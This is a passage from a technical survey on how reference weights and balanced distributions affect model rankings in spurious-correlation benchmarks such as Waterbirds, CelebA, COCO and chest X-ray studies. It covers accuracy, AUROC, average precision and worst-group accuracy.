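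An evaluator who reports only the uniform score could still conclude that D is more robust to the spurious correlation. The risk is greatest when Main is rare. In the nine COCO pairs for which Plumb and colleagues give rates, Main appears in 1% to 4% of the images, so uniform weights multiply its rate by 12 to 50. Comparing the uniform ranking with the equal-within-label ranking separates the two effects, because λ is 0.5 in both and only π differs.

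### When no weights can reverse the order

Let d be the accuracy of model A minus that of model B on a given subgroup. Under any balanced distribution, A leads by

lead = πλ·d(Both) + π(1−λ)·d(Just Main) + (1−π)λ·d(Just Spurious) + (1−π)(1−λ)·d(Neither).

If A is at least as good as B on every subgroup, A dominates B and all four values of d are zero or positive. The weights are never negative, so A's lead cannot be negative and no choice of weights can put B ahead. This result does not assume independence, so it also applies to the original distribution and any reversed one.

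Martinez (2026), in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, reaches the same conclusion for a different measurement, the share of answers in which a generative search engine cites a given source. He also gives an invented example in which the order does reverse. One system succeeds on 30% of open-ended questions and 90% of questions that name the source, while the other succeeds on 50% and 60%. The first system scores higher when open-ended questions have less than 60% of the weight, and the second scores higher when they have more.

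Without dominance, some balanced weights favour each model. Suppose A is better on Both by an amount a, and B is better by at most b on any other subgroup. A's lead is then at least

πλ·a − (1−πλ)·b,

which is positive whenever πλ is greater than b/(a + b). Since π and λ can both be as close to 1 as the evaluator likes, some balanced distribution satisfies this. The same argument works for the other subgroups, because each has nearly all of the weight for some extreme choice of π and λ. For Just Main, for example, π is close to 1 and λ close to 0.

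Those extreme weights may describe data that nobody expects to encounter. If Main appears in 3% of images, πλ cannot exceed 0.03. A model that leads only on Both is then certain to rank above its rival only if its lead there is more than 32 times the rival's greatest lead on any other subgroup. Without dominance, some weights can reverse the ranking, but the evaluator still has to check whether plausible values of π and λ do so.

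If π is fixed, A can lead B at every λ without dominating it. A's lead is linear in λ, so if it is positive at λ = 0 and λ = 1, it is positive everywhere between. Only Just Main and Neither count at λ = 0, and only Both and Just Spurious count at λ = 1. A can therefore be worse on one subgroup as long as it more than makes up for this on the other subgroup that counts at the same value of λ.

Closing the gaps does not necessarily improve a model. Plumb and colleagues imagine a method that lowers a model's accuracy on its better subgroups to the level of the worse ones. Applied to the racket detector, it would reduce accuracy on Both from 86.6% to 41.2% and on Neither from 100% to 99.5%. Both gaps would be zero, but the original detector would dominate the new one. The score would fall from 98.7% to 97.8% with equal-within-label weights and from 81.8% to 70.4% with uniform weights.

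### Checking a range of weights with four calculations

An evaluator who cannot justify a single pair of rates may be able to justify a range for each, such as π between 0.03 and 0.5 and λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The evaluator then needs to compute the lead only at the four corners, where each rate is at one end of its range. The lead is linear in each rate when the other is fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners. If one model leads at all four corners, it leads throughout the ranges by at least its smallest lead at a corner. If different models lead at different corners, the ranking depends on which weights within the ranges are used.

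The fork detectors show why all four calculations matter. So far we have assumed that they are equally accurate on images without forks. Suppose instead that A correctly classifies 97% of images with a table but no fork and 99% of images with neither object, while B correctly classifies 98% and 98.5%. The detectors then differ by at most one point on images without forks, compared with 10 and 15 points on images with forks.

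| π | λ | Reference weights for forks | Score of A (%) | Score of B (%) | Lead of A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1 | Matched-marginal | 97.19 | 97.07 | +0.11 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | Equal-within-label | 97.01 | 97.18 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | None of the three | 71.90 | 75.48 | −3.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Uniform subgroup | 81.50 | 80.38 | +1.13 |

At π = 0.03, matched-marginal weights put A first and equal-within-label weights put B first. Both rankings are the reverse of those by recall. Images without forks have 97% of the weight, so half a point on Neither outweighs 7.5 points of recall. With λ at 0.5, A leads only when forks appear in more than 9.1% of the images.

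The comparison must use the same weights for both models at each corner. Martinez warns against computing a range of scores for each system separately and then subtracting the ranges. For the fork detectors, recall for λ between 0.1 and 0.5 runs from 45% to 65% for A and from 52.5% to 62.5% for B. Subtracting one range from the other would suggest that A is anywhere from 17.5 points behind B to 12.5 ahead. Under common weights, A is between 7.5 points behind and 2.5 ahead. Overlapping ranges do not show that a ranking is unsafe, since a model that is two points better on every subgroup would still have a range that overlaps its rival's.

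Martinez finds the extremes over a range of weights by linear programming, which requires linear constraints. Independence is not a linear constraint when both rates can vary, because the weights are products of π and λ. A half-and-half mixture of two balanced distributions can be badly unbalanced. For example, if every image in one dataset contains both objects and every image in the other contains neither, each dataset is trivially balanced, but the objects always appear together in the combined data. The four corners give the extremes over balanced distributions only, which excludes such mixtures.

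Before computing every corner, an evaluator can use the total variation distance between two sets of weights to bound how far a lead can move. Martinez notes that an average of accuracies between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than this distance. For a lead, the limit is the distance multiplied by the difference between the largest and smallest values of d. In the fork example, d runs from −10 to +15 points, a spread of 25. Matched-marginal weights are at a distance of 0.04 from the original data, so they can change the lead by at most about 1 point. A leads by only 0.64 points on the original data, so this check cannot rule out a reversal, although the lead actually shrinks only to 0.11. For equal-within-label weights, the distance is 0.42, so the check can rule out a reversal only if the lead is larger than 10.5 points.

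Martinez recommends justifying the range of weights before looking at the results, because otherwise it could be chosen to produce a favourable ranking. Since the corner values are calculated from estimated accuracies, he also suggests computing confidence intervals that hold for all subgroups at once and using their lower and upper ends in the calculation. This keeps uncertainty from small samples separate from disagreement about the weights, although the resulting range can be wider than necessary.

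The same scheme also handles an empty subgroup. Its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, so Martinez uses that interval instead of entering a zero. If the racket data had no test images in Just Main, the possible scores would span 1.5 points with equal-within-label weights and 25 points with uniform weights.

### Models whose scores do not depend on the rate of Spurious

A model with no gaps has the same score for every λ. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, show why the same holds for expected loss. Their example is detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute. They consider all distributions with the same rate of pneumonia and the same kinds of X-rays within each subgroup, but different shares of women among the sick and among the healthy.

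Their proof starts by writing the expected loss as a weighted average of four subgroup losses. They assume that among patients with the same diagnosis, the model's predictions have the same distribution for women and men. The loss on sick women then equals the loss on sick men, and likewise for the healthy. Changing the share of women within each diagnosis only shifts weight between equal losses, so the expected loss stays the same.

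The predictors that Makar and colleagues aim for use only the features through which the label affects the image, and they also keep the same loss across this family. Changing only λ therefore cannot reverse the ranking of two such models. This result assumes that those features look the same with and without the attribute. Makar and D'Amour mention electrocardiograms as a case where this assumption fails, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults. Similarly, if forks on tables appear smaller in photographs than forks in people's hands, even a detector that uses only the fork may have a recall gap.

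This family is wider than the set of balanced distributions with the same π, because the rates of Spurious with and without Main can change separately. Accuracy stays the same across the whole family only if each gap is zero; it is not enough for the two gaps to cancel. For example, when both labels are equally common, the gaps cancel for a rule that uses only the digit's colour, but the rule's accuracy is 90% where colour and label agree 90% of the time and 10% where they agree 10% of the time.

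Makar and colleagues bound how much the loss can change when the gaps are small but not zero. Moving from the matched-marginal distribution to another in the family changes the expected loss by a sum over labels. Each term is the product of the label's rate, the change in the attribute's rate within that label, and the gap in loss. They then show that the loss can rise by less than 2τ, where τ is an upper bound on a statistical distance between the model's internal representations of examples with and without the attribute, under matched-marginal weights.

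The same sum works for accuracy and for other starting points. For the racket detector, moving from equal-within-label weights to the original COCO data raises the share of racket pictures with a person from 50% to 99%. This adds 0.03 × 0.49 × 45.4, or 0.67 points. Among the other pictures, the share with a person rises from 50% to about 53%, which subtracts 0.01 points. The total agrees with the rise in the score from 98.7% to 99.3%.

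All of these results are for a fixed rate of Main. Detectors C and D have no gaps, so changing λ never alters their scores, yet their ranking reverses at π = 0.25. Makar and D'Amour note that their definition could be extended to a changing label rate, but that a re-weighted loss, rather than the ordinary loss, would then have to stay constant. Puli and colleagues require the developer to know the label rate. If the test data has a different rate, they re-weight the training data to match it and train a new model.

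Puli and colleagues can leave the rate of the nuisance open because of how they build their predictor. They look for an uncorrelating representation, which is a summary r of the image such that, once label and nuisance are independent, the nuisance adds nothing to what r reveals about the label. From such a summary, the probability of label y is

p(y | r) = p(y)·p(r | y, z) / Σ p(y′)·p(r | y′, z),

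where z is any value of the nuisance that can occur with r, and the sum runs over all labels y′. The formula contains the rate of the label but not the rate of the nuisance. Puli and colleagues prove that every nuisance-randomized distribution with the same label rate has the same set of uncorrelating representations, and that each representation leads to the same predictor. The developer could therefore set λ to 0.1 or 0.5 and, with unlimited data, arrive at the same model.

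The score of that model can still depend on λ, because one term in the formula that Puli and colleagues derive for its performance is an average over the combinations of label and nuisance in the test data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector sorts images into "fork", "no fork" and "unclear", is always right in the first two cases and guesses at random in the third. Pictures with tables are well lit, so only 10% of them are unclear, compared with 40% of the others, and these shares are the same with and without a fork. The three categories form an uncorrelating representation, because once the category is known, the presence of a table doesn't help predict whether there is a fork. But accuracy is 95% with tables and 80% without them, so the score is 80 + 15λ.

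Puli and colleagues prove one result about rankings. Suppose that one uncorrelating representation contains everything about the label that any other could add, as a cut-out of the animal might when the task is to tell cows from penguins. The predictor built on it performs at least as well as every predictor built on another uncorrelating representation, on every distribution with the same label rate. Performance here is the log probability that a model assigns to the correct labels. The theorem therefore rules out reversals between this predictor and those others, as dominance does. It does not cover comparisons with models that use the nuisance, which can do better where the spurious correlation holds, or comparisons between two such models. Fork detectors A and B both use the nuisance, so their order still depends on the choice of λ.

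## How the weights act in AUROC, average precision and worst-group accuracy

Accuracy at a fixed threshold is linear in π and in λ, but many studies report other measures. AUROC depends on λ but not π, average precision depends on both, and worst-group accuracy needs no reference weights.

### AUROC as an average over four kinds of pairs

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's scores separate the two labels without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with Main gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without Main, counting ties as half. A perfect model reaches 1, and random scores give 0.5.

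The image with Main comes from Both or Just Main, and the other image comes from Just Spurious or Neither, so there are four kinds of pairs. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the general formula, in which the weight of each kind is the first subgroup's share of the images with Main times the second subgroup's share of those without. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, call the terms that compare images from different groups xAUC. In a balanced distribution, a share λ of the images has Spurious under either label, so the formula becomes

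AUROC = λ²·P(Both > Just Spurious) + λ(1−λ)·[P(Both > Neither) + P(Just Main > Just Spurious)] + (1−λ)²·P(Just Main > Neither),

where P(Both > Neither), for example, is the probability that a random image from Both outscores a random image from Neither. The rate π does not appear, because every pair has one image from each label, however rare that label is. Equal-within-label and uniform weights therefore always give the same AUROC.

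The table shows the weights for forks and dining tables.

| Pair | Weight | Original data (%) | λ = 0.1 (%) | λ = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, Just Spurious | λ² | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Both, Neither | λ(1−λ) | 70 | 9 | 25 |
| Just Main, Just Spurious | λ(1−λ) | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| Just Main, Neither | (1−λ)² | 22 | 81 | 25 |

Suppose a fork detector adds a fixed bonus to the score of any image with a table. The bonus cancels when both images in a pair have a table or neither does. It helps the detector rank Both above Neither, but makes it harder to rank Just Main above Just Spurious. In the original data, the pairs it helps have 70% of the weight and the pairs it harms have 2%, so a rule that scores images only by whether they have a table gets an AUROC of 0.84. In a balanced distribution, these two kinds of pair have equal weight, and the same rule gets exactly 0.5 for every λ.

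Pairs in which only one image has a table have a total weight of 2λ(1−λ), which is 18% at λ = 0.1 and peaks at 50% at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1, 81% of the weight is on pairs in which neither image has a table, where reliance on tables hardly shows. With matched-marginal weights, AUROC is therefore a weak test of reliance on Spurious when Spurious is rare.

### Two models can change places twice

AUROC is quadratic in λ, so two models can change places twice as λ rises from 0 to 1. Consider two more invented fork detectors. Detector F ignores tables and ranks 88% of every kind of pair correctly. Detector E is better at recognising forks, and ranks 92% of pairs correctly when both images have a table or neither does. But it also adds a bonus for tables, so it is right for 99% of the pairs from Both and Neither and only 60% of those from Just Main and Just Spurious. Its AUROC is

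0.92 − 0.25·λ(1−λ).

E leads when λ is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and F leads in between. E leads 0.898 to 0.880 with matched-marginal weights, while F leads 0.880 to 0.858 with equal-within-label weights. On the original data, E's AUROC is 0.963.

Checking the two ends of a range of λ is enough for accuracy but not for AUROC. E has the higher AUROC at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9 but trails by about two points at λ = 0.5. The evaluator also has to compute the difference in AUROC where its curve turns, if that point lies within the range. As with accuracy, no weights can reverse the order if one model is at least as good on all four kinds of pairs.

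Separate AUROCs for images with and without Spurious don't solve the problem, because they hide E's reliance on tables. E scores 0.92 on both sets and F scores 0.88, so E looks better on each. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns that such comparisons can mislead because they leave out pairs of images from different groups. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that global AUC is not additive over subgroups, and that inconsistent rankings between groups can lower it even when a model does well within each one. The evaluator therefore needs the scores of individual images, or the results for all four kinds of pairs.

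### Chest X-rays with the clinical context balanced

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, re-weighted AUROC in this way on hospital data to test a model that detects 13 findings in chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. In place of Spurious, they used the patient's clinical context, summarised as the probability of the finding given the discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays. A text classifier estimated this probability without using the X-ray. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 across findings.

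Wang and colleagues use matched-marginal weights, so they keep the rate of each finding and the overall distribution of context, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The weight of each X-ray has the same form as in the work of Puli and colleagues,

P(Y=y) / P(Y=y | C=c),

where Y is the finding and C the context. If a finding occurs in 20% of patients, a patient who has it despite an estimated probability of 5% counts four times.

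Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is then the total weight of the correctly detected cases divided by the total weight of all cases. Specificity is the same ratio for patients without the finding. For AUROC, Wang and colleagues weight each pair of patients by the product of their weights.

They also built a second test set by pairing each patient who had the finding with one who did not but had a nearly identical context probability. Context and finding are again independent, but context now has the distribution found among patients with the finding instead of its overall distribution. For a binary attribute, λ is P(Spurious | Main) instead of P(Spurious). The second set also has equal numbers of patients with and without the finding, which doesn't affect AUROC.

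| AUROC | Original test set | Re-weighted | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.811 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
| Mean of all 13 findings | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.681 |

With re-weighting, AUROC fell for all 13 findings, by 0.027 on average, and the drop was statistically significant for six. On the paired set, it fell by 0.121 on average, and every drop was significant. Both tests use the same model and the same X-rays of patients with the finding, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which balanced distribution the evaluator chooses.

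A modest fall in AUROC can also come with a larger fall in sensitivity at a working threshold. At 95% specificity, sensitivity to fluid around the lungs fell from 0.61 on the original data to 0.49 with re-weighting and 0.39 on the paired set.

The drops do not prove that the model infers context from the image. For fluid in the lungs (edema), the model's AUROC was 0.90 among the quarter of patients with the lowest context probability and 0.81 among the quarter with the highest. The paired set gives high-risk patients more weight, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such patients without the finding may have X-rays that are harder to read. The weights are also estimates, and inaccurate probabilities from the text classifier can leave some of the dependence in place. The findings with significant drops under re-weighting were those for which these probabilities were comparatively accurate.

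### Average precision depends on both rates

Precision is the share of flagged images that contain Main. Recall is the model's accuracy on images with Main. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve.

With R for recall and F for the share of images without Main that the model wrongly flags,

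precision = π·R / [π·R + (1−π)·F].

In a balanced distribution, R and F depend on λ but not on π. Precision also depends directly on π, because false alarms come from the images without Main, which make up 1−π of the total. A model that assigns random scores has a precision of π at every threshold, so its average precision is 0.03 when Main appears in 3% of images and 0.5 when it appears in half. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

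The racket detector is a less extreme example. If "yes" and "no" are its only two scores, the formula gives its precision up to recall R. To find the remaining rackets, it would have to flag every image, with a precision of π. Its average precision, summed over these two steps, is R·precision + (1−R)·π.

| π | λ | Recall (%) | False alarms (%) | Precision (%) | Average precision (%) | AUROC (%) |
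|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 45.7 | 0.05 | 96.6 | 45.8 | 72.8 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 63.9 | 0.25 | 88.8 | 57.8 | 81.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 45.7 | 0.05 | 99.9 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.9 | 0.25 | 99.6 | 81.7 | 81.8 |

Raising π from 0.03 to 0.5 adds 24 to 27 points to average precision but does not change AUROC. Raising λ increases recall, because more rackets appear with people, but it lowers precision, because all the false alarms occur in pictures with people.

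The rate of Main can also reverse a ranking by average precision. Detectors C and D from the previous section have no gaps. C has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and D has 75% and 10%. If their yes-or-no answers are again the only scores, C has the higher average precision at π = 0.03 (17.4% versus 14.9%), and D has the higher at π = 0.5 (78.7% versus 75.4%). D has the higher AUROC in both cases (82.5% versus 77.5%).

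Plumb and colleagues use accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 when the two labels are equally common and average precision when they are not. They compute balanced average precision as the area under the precision-recall curve for the balanced distribution. Since they keep π as in the data, the result has to be compared with the average precision of random scores, which differs from task to task. In one of their experiments, a model tells runways from streets and relies on aeroplanes to recognise a runway. Its average precision is 95.0% on the original data and 48.9% on the balanced distribution. Runways make up 8% of the training images, and if the test data are similar, random scores would reach about 8%. With uniform weights, they would reach 50%.

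### Average gaps over all thresholds

The recall and hallucination gaps also depend on the threshold, so Plumb and colleagues average them by plotting the absolute value of each gap against recall on the balanced distribution and taking the area under the curve. For the racket detector, over eight trials, their method SPIRE reduced the average recall gap by 31.4% and the average hallucination gap by 25.0%, while balanced average precision rose by only 0.6%.

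Although the horizontal axis comes from the balanced distribution, the average recall gap turns out not to depend on the reference weights. Write g for the recall gap at a given threshold. Recall is then A(Just Main) + λg, and the area is

∫|g| dR = ∫|g| dA(Just Main) + λ·∫|g| dg.

The gap is zero both when the model flags nothing and when it flags everything. The last integral therefore starts and ends at the same value of g, so it is zero and λ drops out. If the model favours images with Spurious at every threshold, the area equals the probability that a random image from Both scores higher than a random image from Just Main, minus one half.

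No such cancellation occurs for the average hallucination gap, where λ determines how much each threshold counts. A small λ gives more weight to low thresholds, which is where a detector that relies on people mostly finds the rackets that appear without people.

### Worst-group accuracy as the minimum over all weights

Worst-group accuracy does not require choosing weights. A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the smallest term. A model's lowest subgroup accuracy is therefore the lowest score that any reference weights could give it. Yang and colleagues state the same equivalence for training, where minimising the highest expected loss over all mixtures of the subgroups amounts to minimising the loss on the worst subgroup.

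Allowing only balanced distributions does not change this minimum, because setting π and λ each to 0 or 1 puts all of the weight on one subgroup and makes Main and Spurious independent. But fixing π raises the minimum considerably. When 3% of images contain rackets, the racket detector's lowest balanced score is 98.2%, at λ = 0, whereas its worst-group accuracy is 41.2%, the score it would get if every image contained a racket and no person.

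The worst subgroup can also differ between the models in a comparison. Suppose two fork detectors, G and H, are equally accurate on Both and on Neither. G scores 60% on forks without tables and 95% on tables without forks, and H scores 85% and 62%. H has the higher worst-group accuracy, 62% to 60%, but this compares H on tables without forks with G on forks without tables. H is 25 points better than G on forks without tables and 33 points worse on tables without forks. G leads under all three references, by 2.5 points with matched-marginal weights, 15.6 with equal-within-label weights and 2.0 with uniform weights.

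| | Just Main (%) | Just Spurious (%) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector G | 60 | 95 | Just Main |
| Detector H | 85 | 62 | Just Spurious |

Worst-group accuracy also depends on a single subgroup, so it has the full sampling error of that subgroup's accuracy. Changes in accuracy elsewhere don't affect the score unless another subgroup falls below the current worst.

A high AUROC on data that contain the spurious correlation does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to stop training if the validation data have no attribute labels. Across 12 datasets, stopping at the highest AUROC gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 6.7 points below that of the best stopping point. The gap was 10.2 points when training stopped at the highest overall accuracy. The best rule was to stop when accuracy on the least accurate class peaked,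 which reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

### The trade-off with precision

In 2023, Yang and colleagues reported that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. They called this a fundamental trade-off and warned against using worst-group accuracy as the only measure, especially in medical diagnosis. (Their tables also have a column for average precision, but there the term means the mean precision over the classes, not an area under a curve.)

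The trade-off appears in their detailed results for only one of the two best-known datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. The table compares ordinary training with three other methods on both datasets. MMD makes the model's internal features similar across groups, GroupDRO gives more weight in training to groups with larger errors, and DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data.

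| | CelebA: worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA: worst-case precision (%) | Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds: worst-case precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| MMD | 24.4 | 90.1 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| GroupDRO | 89.0 | 61.5 | 78.6 | 70.9 |
| DFR | 90.4 | 63.2 | 91.0 | 77.5 |

On Waterbirds, all three methods improve both measures. Ordinary training leaves room for improvement on both Waterbirds classes, where its average accuracy is 84.1%, compared with 95.1% on CelebA.

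The low share of blond faces, only about 15% of the training set, probably explains much of the trade-off on CelebA. If the test set has a similar share, the average and balanced accuracies that Yang and colleagues report imply that GroupDRO raises recall on blond faces from about 91% to 96% and lowers accuracy on the others from about 96% to 91%. The two changes are the same size, but there are nearly six times as many faces without blond hair, so the extra false positives far outnumber the extra correct detections. If the two labels were equally common and all else stayed the same, worst-case precision would be about 91% for both ordinary training and GroupDRO, which would remove nearly all of the 15-point difference in precision. The difference in worst-group accuracy would stay at 26 points.

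## How much rankings change in published results

Published experiments contain clear ranking reversals when the subgroup weights change from the original distribution to a balanced one. To compare rankings under two different balanced distributions, a reader needs either each model's scores under both or its accuracy on all four subgroups.

### From the original distribution to a balanced one

Plumb and colleagues score the same models on both distributions in four experiments. The baseline is an image classifier trained in the ordinary way. Their own method, SPIRE, retrains the baseline with edited images. Feature Splitting (FS) retrains it on the assumption that half of its features are for recognising objects in their usual surroundings and the other half are for recognising them elsewhere. Plumb and colleagues chose FS because it had the best average balanced accuracy of five earlier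 methods in their controlled experiments.

Each experiment has 8 or 16 trials. Every method starts from the baseline model, so its results are not independent of the baseline's. Plumb and colleagues therefore report how much the difference between a method and the baseline varies across trials. The table gives the baseline's average precision and each method's lead over it in points, with the standard deviation of that lead in parentheses.

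| Task | Trials | Model | Original distribution | Balanced distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway or street | 16 | Baseline | 95.0 | 48.9 |
| | | SPIRE | −2.2 (1.6) | +34.3 (7.3) |
| | | FS | −1.3 (1.3) | −1.1 (8.6) |
| 29 pairs of COCO objects | 8 | Baseline | 64.1 | 46.2 |
| | | SPIRE | −0.4 (0.1) | +1.1 (0.5) |
| | | FS | −1.6 (1.0) | −1.5 (1.9) |
| Tennis racket | 8 | Baseline | 93.9 | 79.9 |
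| | | SPIRE | −1.0 (0.4) | +0.6 (1.3) |
| | | SPIRE-R | +0.1 (0.6) | +1.1 (1.7) |
| | | FS | −1.0 (1.0) | +0.8 (2.2) |
| Malignant skin lesion | 8 | Baseline | 78.3 | 71.0 |
| | | SPIRE-EM | +0.5 (4.9) | +5.4 (2.4) |
| | | FS | −7.6 (6.8) | −3.0 (3.8) |

SPIRE-R and SPIRE-EM are variants for data without object outlines. SPIRE-R edits the model's internal representation of an image instead of the image, and SPIRE-EM uses a separate program to find the coloured stickers.

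The ranking reverses in four of the nine comparisons with the baseline. In all four, the baseline leads on the original distribution and trails on the balanced one, as expected if it relies on the spurious object.

The largest reversal is in the task of telling runways from streets, where SPIRE ranks last of the three models on the original distribution, with an average precision of 92.8%, and first on the balanced one, with 83.2%. Removing the aeroplanes from runway pictures changed the baseline's answer 50.7% of the time. SPIRE cannot turn a runway into a street by editing a few objects, so for this task it removes aeroplanes from every picture that has them and adds them to every picture that does not.

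In this task, SPIRE leads under balanced weighting by nearly five times the standard deviation across trials. It trails on the original data by only 1.4 standard deviations, so a single trial could have shown no deficit. Over 16 trials, however, the average deficit is about 5.5 standard errors from zero, so the ranking clearly reverses between the two evaluations.

The reversal across the 29 pairs of COCO objects is small, but large relative to the variation between trials. The baseline leads SPIRE by 64.1% to 63.7% on the original distribution and trails it by 46.2% to 47.3% on the balanced one. The scores on the two distributions differ in what they average as well as in their weights, since the original score is an average over object classes and the balanced score is an average over pairs. SPIRE raised balanced average precision for 21 of the 29 pairs.

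Tuning may have helped SPIRE in this experiment. Plumb and colleagues chose how many edited images to add by measuring balanced average precision on held-out training data, the same kind of score on which SPIRE then led. They tried to tune FS the same way, but the resulting configuration performed poorly, so they returned to its default setting.

The two reversals for tennis rackets are much less certain. SPIRE and FS lead the baseline on the balanced distribution by 0.6 and 0.8 points, and the standard errors over eight trials are about 0.5 and 0.8. All four models are within 1.1 points of each other on that distribution, so the experiment does not establish an order among them.

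Plumb and colleagues also checked their COCO results by testing the models, without retraining, on UnRel and SpatialSense, two datasets of objects in unusual contexts. SPIRE's mean average precision exceeds the baseline's on both, by 41.3% to 38.9% on UnRel and by 20.7% to 20.3% on SpatialSense. This agrees with the ranking on the balanced COCO distribution and contradicts the ranking on the original one. FS trails the baseline on SpatialSense, as it did on the balanced distribution, but leads it slightly on UnRel.

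### Waterbirds under three balanced distributions

All of these balanced scores use equal-within-label weights, so we cannot tell from them whether matched-marginal weights would rank the methods differently. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports the accuracy of three models on all four Waterbirds subgroups, so we can calculate each model's score under any weights.

The first model is trained in the ordinary way. To train the second, Kumar blurs each training image and checks whether the first model changes its answer. He reasons that the model classifies most images by a shared rule based on the background but has to memorise the exceptions, and that blurring is more likely to change its answers on memorised images. The answer changed for about 70% of the images in each of the two rare subgroups and for 7.3% and 3.5% of those in the two common ones. He then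 splits each kind of bird into images with changed and unchanged answers, and retrains a model so that each of the four resulting groups appears equally often. The last model uses the true subgroup labels to balance the groups instead.

The upper half of the next table contains the subgroup accuracies, and the lower half the scores computed from them. The original and matched-marginal weights use the training shares.

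| | Ordinary training (%) | Detected groups (%) | True groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (waterbird on water) | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |
| Just Main (waterbird on land) | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Just Spurious (landbird on water) | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Neither (landbird on land) | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Score, original weights | 97.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| Score, matched-marginal weights | 87.7 | 91.3 | 93.2 |
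| Score, equal-within-label weights | 85.7 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| Score, uniform subgroup weights | 82.1 | 88.3 | 91.1 |

Moving from the original weights to any of the three balanced distributions reverses the whole ranking. Ordinary training ranks first on the original distribution because landbirds on land have 73% of the weight, and it is 1.9 and 2.9 points better on them than the two retrained models. On the balanced distributions, the model with true groups ranks first and ordinary training ranks last.

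The rate of water backgrounds cannot change this order as long as the share of waterbirds matches the training data. The three scores are 89.9%, 93.9% and 94.2% when λ is 0, and 81.5%, 83.9% and 90.2% when λ is 1. The order is the same at both ends, so it also holds in between.

The size of each lead does depend on the weights. The model with true groups leads the one with detected groups by 1.9 points under matched-marginal weights and by more than 3 points under equal-within-label weights, so the two weightings give quite different estimates of how much the true group labels help.

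The agreement between references also depends on the rates in Waterbirds. Suppose that three fork detectors had the same subgroup accuracies as these models, and that forks and dining tables appeared at their COCO rates. Ordinary training would then come first under matched-marginal weights, with 96.4%, followed by true groups with 95.8% and detected groups with 95.7%. Under equal-within-label weights, ordinary training would still come last, with 88.4%, behind true groups with 93.1% and detected groups with 89.3%.

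This reversal comes mainly from images without Main. Matching gives 87% of the weight to images with neither object, where ordinary training is best, while equal-within-label weights give 48.5% to images of tables without forks, where ordinary training is worst. The calculation is hypothetical but uses accuracies from real models. It shows that stable rankings on Waterbirds do not guarantee stability on data where both Main and Spurious are rare.

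Kumar's results are also a limited test because he trained each model only once and two of the three models were designed for balance in similar ways. The model with detected groups gains 23.5 points on waterbirds on land and loses only 0.1 on waterbirds on water. Because the gain is so much larger than the loss, the model's average over waterbirds rises under almost any weights. The invented fork detectors A and B swapped ranks because their gain and loss were similar.

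### Disagreements that come from the dataset

Method rankings can also differ between studies because the data differ. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues reported on different datasets. Worst-group accuracy uses no reference weights, so a choice between balanced distributions cannot explain any disagreement in the rankings.

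Bell and colleagues find that methods' results on Waterbirds correlate only mildly with their results on CelebA and negatively with their results on NICO++. DFR, the last-layer retraining method, is the best on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores vary about equally on Waterbirds and NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement does not come from one dataset having become too easy to tell the methods apart.

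This may be partly because the datasets do not test the same thing. Bell and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another with more weight on small groups, then compare how much probability each assigns to the correct labels in the worst test group. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, so the re-weighted model does much better on both. For NICO++ it is −0.47, which suggests that the spurious correlation is probably not the main difficulty in that dataset.

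Changing the weights can hardly affect any score if every model in a comparison is about equally accurate on all groups. In the same study, the standard deviation of an ordinary model's accuracy across groups is 23.6 points on CelebA but only 0.65 on ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures with a challenge based on their backgrounds.

### Re-weighted benchmarks without a spurious attribute

Three studies from 2026 measure how weights affect benchmark results in settings without a spurious correlation. They are useful as analogies but do not estimate how often rankings would differ between two balanced distributions.

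*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 12 language models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, on a four-level scale from monitoring at home to the emergency department. Of the 527 cases with a single correct level, 262 are emergencies. Ordinary accuracy therefore gives emergencies about half of the weight, and weighting the four levels equally reduces this to a quarter.

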